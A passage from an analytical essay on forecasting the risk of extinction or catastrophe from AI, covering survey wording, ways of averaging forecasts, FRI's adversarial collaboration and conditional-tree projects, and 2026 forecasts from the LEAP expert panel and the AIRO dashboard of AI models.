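| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by humans losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet its median and mean were both higher. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, found the same pattern.

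Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A story with a specific mechanism is easier to imagine than a general outcome, so people judge it more likely even though it covers fewer cases. The medians make the effect look larger than it was, because most people answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI would be capable of or when. These are fair objections to reading the answers as a careful risk analysis. But the version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism produced the highest estimates, so more detail might not have made respondents less worried.

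Nearly all respondents received a fourth question, the one Manifold's traders are betting on. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

This question produced the lowest mean, even though it assumes very advanced AI and includes bad outcomes other than extinction, which should arguably have made its estimates the highest. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes probably reminded people of the good and middling ones, while the other questions mentioned only disaster.

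Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, and for some purposes they are. More than a third of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, whichever version of the question they saw. But the choice of question can affect whether AI researchers appear to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

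These figures combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so none of them is a probability of extinction alone. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 4% chance should answer 5%, and so should someone who gives extinction 5% and disempowerment 0%. Their answers look the same in the survey. Comparing the survey's 5% with the 3% that AI experts in the XPT gave for extinction would therefore be a mistake, even if the deadlines matched.

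Wording had a large effect on timing too. Respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues were surprised, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, although they suggest several ways in which people may have understood the questions differently. The gap matters for any question about extinction by 2100, because 2047 is about half a century before that deadline and 2116 is after it.

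AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

### What counts as catastrophic

A broad definition can make a probability much larger without anyone being more worried. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures.

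An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the number needed for a global catastrophe under the XPT's definition, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

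The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Next were cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, and the centralisation of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits at 18%. An expert who expected a government to use AI to entrench its power, without killing anyone, would have had good reason to give a high probability. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* began by reporting a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack that killed no one would also have contributed to that figure.

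The study does not give an overall chance of catastrophe either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, since an AI that helps to build a weapon also has dangerous capabilities. If the same few events accounted for most of them, the total could be close to 21.5%.

The effect of the definition is easier to see when the same group answers under two definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, the panel's median for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The estimate under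 the first definition was 12 to 62 times as high as under the second.

Forecasters may also fail to notice how extreme a threshold is. In a comment on FRI's 2023 plans, Vasco Grilo pointed out that a population below 5,000 means a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo guessed that many XPT participants had been picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Grilo proposed asking about several thresholds in between, which would force people to think about how a disaster would progress from one to the next.

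### Median, mean and geometric mean

Researchers also have to combine the answers, and with forecasts this far apart the method matters as much as the wording. Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1%. The mean is

(0.001 + 0.1 + 1 + 5 + 30) / 5 = 7.2%

The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is 0.0047, which converts back into a probability of 0.47%. The arithmetic mean of the same five probabilities is 15 times as large.

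Changing a single forecast shows what each method responds to:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 7.2% | 0.47% |
| Highest raised from 30% to 60% | 1% | 13.2% | 0.60% |
| Lowest cut from 0.001% to 0.000001% | 1% | 7.2% | 0.12% |
| Lowest cut to zero | 1% | 7.2% | 0% |

The median is the middle forecast, so joke answers and typing errors have little effect on it, but it also doesn't reflect how high the most worried people's forecasts are. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives equal weight to every tenfold difference between small probabilities, so one extremely low forecast can drag it down. A single zero makes it zero, which would have happened in the XPT if the organisers had not removed or adjusted the zeros.

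Whether to combine forecasts with the mean or the geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. For example, one forecaster might put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and another at 1%. If both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, the best estimate is the geometric mean, about 0.1%. If they instead hold different theories, one of which is right, and an observer has no reason to favor either, the observer should use the mean, about 0.5%.

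Forecasts of extinction probably contain both kinds of disagreement. Some people are bad at estimating small probabilities, but people also disagree about how the world works, including whether AI will escape human control. In the second case, a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should pay attention to the mean, because ignoring it would be a large risk if the pessimists turned out to be right.

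On Metaculus, lbiii's question about AI reducing the population below 5,000 had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% among 44 forecasters in January 2025. If half of them gave 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Nine people at 90% and 35 at 1% would produce almost exactly these figures. Reporting the median as the community's view leaves out a large minority who thought the danger was very high, but the mean may be a number that none of the forecasters believed. The gap was smaller on the extinction question in July 2019, when the median was 1% and the mean was 8%.

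People who compare projects often mix means and medians without saying so. The XPT's headline figures are medians, while MIT's are means. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances was more than three times the median.

On ordinary questions, researchers can test which method works best. Han and Budescu describe an analysis of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which the most accurate approach was to adjust each forecast and then average the logarithms of the odds. A common form of adjustment replaces a probability p with

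p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A γ above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, to correct for people's reluctance to give extreme answers. In some data, such as the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the best γ for most forecasts was below 1, which pulls them towards 50%.

The adjustment is modest for a forecast of 70%, but it changes an extinction forecast of 1% to 0.01% if γ is 2 and to 9% if γ is 0.5. Analysts normally choose the γ that would have made past forecasts most accurate, which they cannot do for extinction.

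## Near-term questions chosen to inform the extinction estimate

Even with better wording and averaging, researchers cannot test a forecast of extinction against an outcome, so some look for events that people will be able to observe within a few years and that ought to change a forecaster's estimate. One such event might be an AI copying itself to other computers and resisting attempts to shut it down. An organiser can score forecasters on how well they predicted the event, and the forecasters can revise their estimates of extinction once they know whether it happened.

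### What makes a question informative

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. A warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and if it appears, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 25%. These numbers also determine the estimate if the sign does not appear, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%:

(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.80 = 6.25%

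The value of information is how much the forecaster expects the answer to change the estimate. One way to calculate it is to square each possible change and take the weighted average:

0.20 × (0.25 − 0.10)² + 0.80 × (0.0625 − 0.10)² = 0.0056

For comparison, imagine an oracle that reveals whether extinction will happen. The estimate would then jump to 100% or fall to zero:

0.10 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.09

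The warning sign is therefore worth about 6% of the maximum. These figures also equal the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score on the extinction question, if anyone could calculate that score.

A question is valuable only if its answer is uncertain and could change the extinction estimate. If the same warning sign had a 1% chance of appearing, the question's value would drop to 0.25% of the maximum.

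FRI uses a different formula, explained in an appendix to *Conditional Trees*, its 2024 report on finding informative questions. In place of the squared change, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a change from p to q, this is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

FRI averages this over the possible answers and divides by the value of the oracle. The warning sign in the example then scores 7.9% instead of 6.25%.

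The choice of formula matters more when the estimate is low. Suppose someone gives extinction a 0.1% chance and sees a 1% chance of a sign that would raise this estimate to 1%. The sign is worth 0.08% of the maximum by squared change, but 1.8% by FRI's formula. FRI's formula is related to the logarithmic score as squared change is to the Brier score, so, like the logarithmic score, it is sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

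A low estimate also limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large upward revision. To be consistent, a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%.

### Sceptics and worried experts look for questions together

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI, whom it called "concerned", and 11 "skeptics". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had taken part in the XPT and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy,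 which funded the project, recommended many of them.

Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition, much narrower than Ord's, covered extinction and a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views. Together with FRI, they came up with about 250 ideas for questions. They then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones.

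The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public, rather than anything the sceptics had said. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

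The question that most narrowed the disagreement between pairs of opponents was about METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

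Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would close about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points of disagreement. These figures describe one pair of participants, who were in the middle when FRI ranked all 121 possible pairs by how much the question would narrow their disagreement. Under the aliases FRI gave them, their forecasts were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
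| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them to 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. FRI used a compromise between their forecasts, a 22.2% chance of "yes", so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

This is only 1.0 points below the present gap. FRI gives a slightly higher figure because it measured the disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls by 5.35%, and then took 5.35% of 22.7 points.

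Even this small improvement depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the near future. If Yael is right that "yes" has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible estimates average to the current one. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points. Their estimates move closer mainly when dangerous abilities that Yael thought fairly likely don't appear.

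FRI identified the most informative question for each participant, which varied from person to person. The median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among sceptics.

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about the opinions of people it already trusted. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would halve their own estimates. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Such questions are easy to resolve, but they leave open what evidence would persuade the researchers or superforecasters.

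Several popular topics were not useful as indicators. In each group, the median member would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required companies to test AI models before releasing them.

### What the two groups agreed on and what divided them

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm meant extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Their medians for when this would happen were very different:

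| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

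The agreement about the next thousand years doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction, because it also covers harms far short of extinction. When FRI asked about AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% for the concerned group and about 0.02% for the sceptics. The concerned group also gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%, so the dispute was not mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

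The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants noted that many large mammals went extinct after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside a more intelligent AI. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted evidence of AI behaving dangerously.

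Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to interpret this. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the concerned group may not prefer theoretical arguments in general. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. The first point plausibly explains the difference in style. The second would be stronger if a good short-term record were known to carry over to forecasts about extinction, but accuracy on the resolved XPT questions had no clear connection with participants' estimates of the risk.

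### Building questions from interviews

FRI's other project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and began with interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. According to *Conditional Trees*, the interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability if they happened. After choosing the best one, the interviewee assumed it had happened and looked for another event by about 2050, then another by about 2070.

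FRI calls the result a conditional tree because, in a diagram, each event is a point where the future branches into "yes" and "no". Most interviewees did not have time to write precise resolution rules, so FRI's staff turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their questions was among the most valuable.

Eight superforecasters then gave one-minute forecasts on the questions, which FRI used, with other criteria, to choose a shortlist. All eight had been in the adversarial collaboration, so the two projects are not independent. They spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 concerned experts each rated a few of them. The average values, as a percentage of the maximum, included:

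| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the response ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
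| Experts expect that someone could cheaply make a pathogen able to cause extinction | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters found questions about AI causing visible harm most informative. Experts cared more about alignment, but their two most informative questions have deadlines in 2070. For experts, questions resolving in 2030 had an average value of 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for later ones. If the experts are right, the questions most useful for estimating extinction risk will resolve too late to inform decisions in the next few years.

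Some of the averages depend heavily on one person. The question about AI restricting people's votes, travel or money averaged 3.6% among superforecasters, but one of them rated it at 25% and the other seven ratings average about 0.5%. The forecaster who rated it at 25% gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

FRI compared the questions from the interviews with ten popular questions about AI on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The popular questions included whether AI would be able to make films or play chess well, and the superforecasters learned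 almost nothing about extinction from either.

The comparison is biased towards FRI's method, because most of the interview questions were shortlisted for seeming informative, while FRI chose the platform questions for their popularity. Leaving out the 25% rating would also reduce the ninefold difference to roughly sixfold. Even so, interviewing people is probably a better way to find warning signs of extinction than picking the questions with the most forecasters.

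Events can also be more informative in combination. In a later survey, superforecasters gave an average 0.94% chance that AI would cause extinction. They then considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. If all four events happened, their estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%.

### What the questions have shown so far

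Most of the questions in the two projects have deadlines in 2030 or later, but a few from the interviews have earlier ones. One, with a deadline in 2026, resolves "yes" if at least two of three conditions hold: AI alone has written three academic reviews in respectable journals, AI alone has written three apps in commercial use, and more than 70% of researchers who published leading mechanical engineering papers say they could not do their current research without AI. Checking the first two conditions requires proof that nobody helped the AI, and checking the third requires a special survey.

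Another question from the adversarial collaboration asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the proofs that AI produced in 2026 probably mean the answer is "yes". The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group expected a "yes" to make it much more worried. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% given a "yes" and 0.10% given a "no". The concerned group's was lower given a "yes", at 20% compared with about 24%.

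### Whether people change their minds as they predict

Near-term questions solve only part of the scoring problem. In the example at the start of this section, an organiser can score the 20% forecast of a warning sign once the deadline passes. But nobody can check whether the chance of extinction should then be 25%, because this number is itself a forecast of extinction.

Forecasters may also not know how they would react. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would change their estimates little. Yet several lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

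Answers also changed when people had longer to think. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Given ten minutes, the median concerned forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. Given an hour, the median was 17%, below their forecast without assuming any such disaster. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some forecasters may have expected the deaths to lead to strict controls on AI, while others may have taken them as proof that control had already failed.

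One sceptic noticed a contradiction in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would make them change it, almost certainly upwards. Forecasters who expect their estimate to rise on average should raise it now, so the sceptic raised theirs tenfold.

Estimates can also change before any of the chosen questions resolves. In July 2023, the superforecasters in the conditional trees project gave AI an average 0.25% chance of causing extinction. In the survey that began the following February, their average was 0.94%. Most of the increase came from two people who roughly quadrupled their estimates. *Conditional Trees* suggests that they may have been responding to events in between or to the exercise of thinking through combinations of answers.

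FRI could survey the participants again after 2030 and compare their new estimates with the ones they predicted. This would test how well they predict changes in their own estimates, but not whether they react correctly to evidence. A forecaster who said that nothing would change their mind, and then ignored every warning sign, would pass. FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where researchers soon learn the result and can check whether the questions people consider informative help to predict it.

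### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

A conditional forecast gives the probability of extinction in futures where some event has happened. It does not give the effect of the event, because those futures may differ in other ways. For example, governments may be more likely to regulate AI if it turns out to be dangerous. Suppose that there is a 30% chance of this, and that a proposed law would reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter whether AI is dangerous or not:

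| | AI is dangerous (30%) | AI is fairly safe (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of extinction without the law | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction with the law | 15% | 0.75% |

The law would lower the chance of extinction from 6.7% if no government ever passed it to 5.0% if it were passed in every case. Yet the chance is 9.75% in cases where the law passes, because AI is probably dangerous in those cases, and only 2.8% where it does not. A reader could easily mistake this difference for the law's effect and conclude that it more than triples the risk.

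Hanson's refuge tickets tied to a particular policy have the same weakness. A government might start a geoengineering programme because climate change was already severe, and the tickets would then be expensive even if the programme helped.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could read this as asking about the effect of the event alone or about everything the event would reveal about the world, and the researchers believe most took it the second way. That is the right reading for someone who wants to know how worried to be after the event, but not for someone deciding whether to cause it.

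The difference was clearest on a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. By FRI's measure, this was the most informative question for the concerned group. But across both groups, ten people said that such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way, and neither view required believing that growth itself would be helpful or harmful.

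To estimate a policy's effect, an organiser could ask forecasters to imagine that a government adopts it for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. In the 2020 COVID-19 study, forecasters similarly assumed that the government adopted each policy immediately. Answers to such questions would be more useful to a government choosing between policies, but nobody could score them, because the outcomes with and without a policy can't both be observed.

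## Forecasts of 2026 from an expert panel and from AI models

In 2026 FRI collected two new sets of forecasts about the risk from AI, one from LEAP, its expert panel, and one from AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The headline questions in both concern a global catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity. A disaster that left seven billion people alive would count, so the headline figures are not probabilities of extinction.

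### LEAP's panel

FRI wanted LEAP to include the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, whereas the XPT had relied on a convenience sample. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI had recruited 339 experts by November 2025, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and surveys the public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

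Panelists spend far less time on each question than XPT participants did. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes to complete a whole survey. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, but individuals disagreed widely. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's uncertainty.

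### The ninth wave

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe overall, and also on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave and, for the first row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

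| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Panelists explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

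The three rows fit together reasonably well. In 2025, experts expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been slow and 23% to say it had been rapid. These are vote shares, not probabilities, but they can serve as rough weights, with the remaining 49% going to moderate progress. If m is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress, then

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 5%

and m is 4.4%. The same calculation for 2050 gives 1.2%. Both answers lie between the slow and rapid forecasts, as they should.

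The experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The median for 2100 rose to 15% if they assumed rapid AI progress. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves five percentage points in both cases. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 6.7% and again leaves about five points for other causes. The experts therefore seem to have expected faster AI progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes. Some panelists rejected this separation and argued that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe.

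The experts' 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is between the XPT's medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Their 10% for a catastrophe from any cause is close to the XPT superforecasters' 9% and half the XPT experts' 20%. FRI recruited the two groups of experts very differently, so the lower figures don't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. For extinction caused by AI, the public had given the higher figure in FRI's survey of graduates alongside the XPT, at 2% compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. Different people answered the two surveys, but the results suggest that the public distinguishes less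 than superforecasters do between a disaster of that size and human extinction.

### Whether ordinary deaths count

In the ninth wave's question, a catastrophe occurs if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period have died by its end. Read literally, this includes people who die of old age. Roughly 300 million people die of ordinary causes in five years, or 3.7% of the 8.2 billion alive today, though the exact share is slightly lower because deaths of babies born during the period do not count. A disaster would then need to cause only about 520 million additional deaths to reach the threshold of 820 million.

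The number would shrink as the population aged. If the population levelled off at 10 billion and people lived to 80 on average, one person in 80 would die each year, or just over 6% in five years. A disaster that killed another 375 million people would bring the total to 10%.

This definition covers only the people alive at the start, so births make no difference. Under Metaculus' wording, which requires a net fall in population, a disaster today would have to kill about 1.15 billion people, more than twice as many as under the literal reading of LEAP's wording.

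Panelists probably did not make these calculations. FRI also describes the question as one about a catastrophe "leading to the deaths" of more than 10% of the population, which suggests that the disaster itself must kill that many. The two readings differ only for disasters that kill between about 6% and 10% of people, but that difference matters to a forecaster who thinks such disasters are much more common than larger ones.

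### AIRO's forecasts

FRI launched AIRO on 11 September 2026. The dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the models every week. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model receives the questions in a program that lets it choose its own web searches and read the results. The model then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of the four answers, which is the average of the middle two.

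The questions cover periods from six months to the end of the century. Besides catastrophes, the models forecast human disempowerment and the total harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. The thresholds for total harm combine deaths, illness and economic damage, counting $220 billion in damage the same as 100,000 deaths.

AIRO's definition of a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the global population, which clearly excludes ordinary deaths. For the AI version, AI has to be the proximate cause. The forecasts from 10 September are:

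| Event | Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Within 12 months | 0.04% | |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2030 | 1.1% | |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
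| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models gave higher probabilities than the experts, even though the models' threshold is, if anything, harder to meet. The gap widens after 2030. AIRO's figures imply a yearly risk from AI of about 0.1% until the end of 2030, 0.3% from then until 2050 and 0.14% for the rest of the century. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of less than 0.1% throughout.

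Greater confidence in rapid AI progress could explain only part of this. When experts assumed rapid progress, they put the risk from AI at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, still below AIRO's unconditional figures. The models must also be assigning a higher risk to powerful AI than the median expert does. They had three more months of news, but one summer's events seem unlikely to triple the risk by 2050.

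The four models also disagreed with one another. Their forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the outlier, and its forecast was at most a third of Fable 5.1's, although both models come from the same company and had access to the same web.

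Because there are only four models, replacing one can change the headline figure substantially. If FRI had replaced GPT-6 Astra with a second model that answered 1.5%, the forecast for 2050 would have fallen from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. FRI will have to replace models as companies release stronger ones, so a change in AIRO's estimate may reflect a change in the list of models rather than a change in the world.

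The launch post compares the experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The experts' figures are for a catastrophe, a broader event that includes extinction. Anyone who gives extinction a 25% chance must think a catastrophe at least that likely, so Amodei and the panel are at least as far apart as the comparison suggests.

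### Forecasts that depend on AI capability

AIRO also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first forecasts the highest ECI score any AI will have in six months. On 10 September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimates the risks again, assuming that the score will be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level that the forecast gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded.

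Under this assumption, the models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. That is a large increase for half a year of somewhat faster progress. LEAP's experts raised their forecast for 2030 by a factor of 3.3 when they assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by the end of that year.

In March 2027, FRI will be able to check the ECI's value and whether the models revise their forecasts in the direction they predicted. That would be useful if the same models are still in use, but it would not show whether 0.67% was the right estimate.

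The models' answers to conditional questions may be unreliable. Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI models on such questions in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and sometimes seemed not to understand the concept. Newer models have probably improved, but the researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. FRI is preparing a new benchmark.

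It is also testing whether models can tell a conditional forecast from a causal one, using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and continue from that point many times. They then know how much that decision changed the probability of each outcome, which nobody can observe in real history.

### The record on short-term questions

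The case for trusting AIRO rests mainly on ForecastBench, FRI's test of how well AI models predict real events. Epoch AI points out that the models cannot have seen the answers in training, because the answers don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI generates the other half automatically from databases of conflicts, share prices, economic statistics and similar records.

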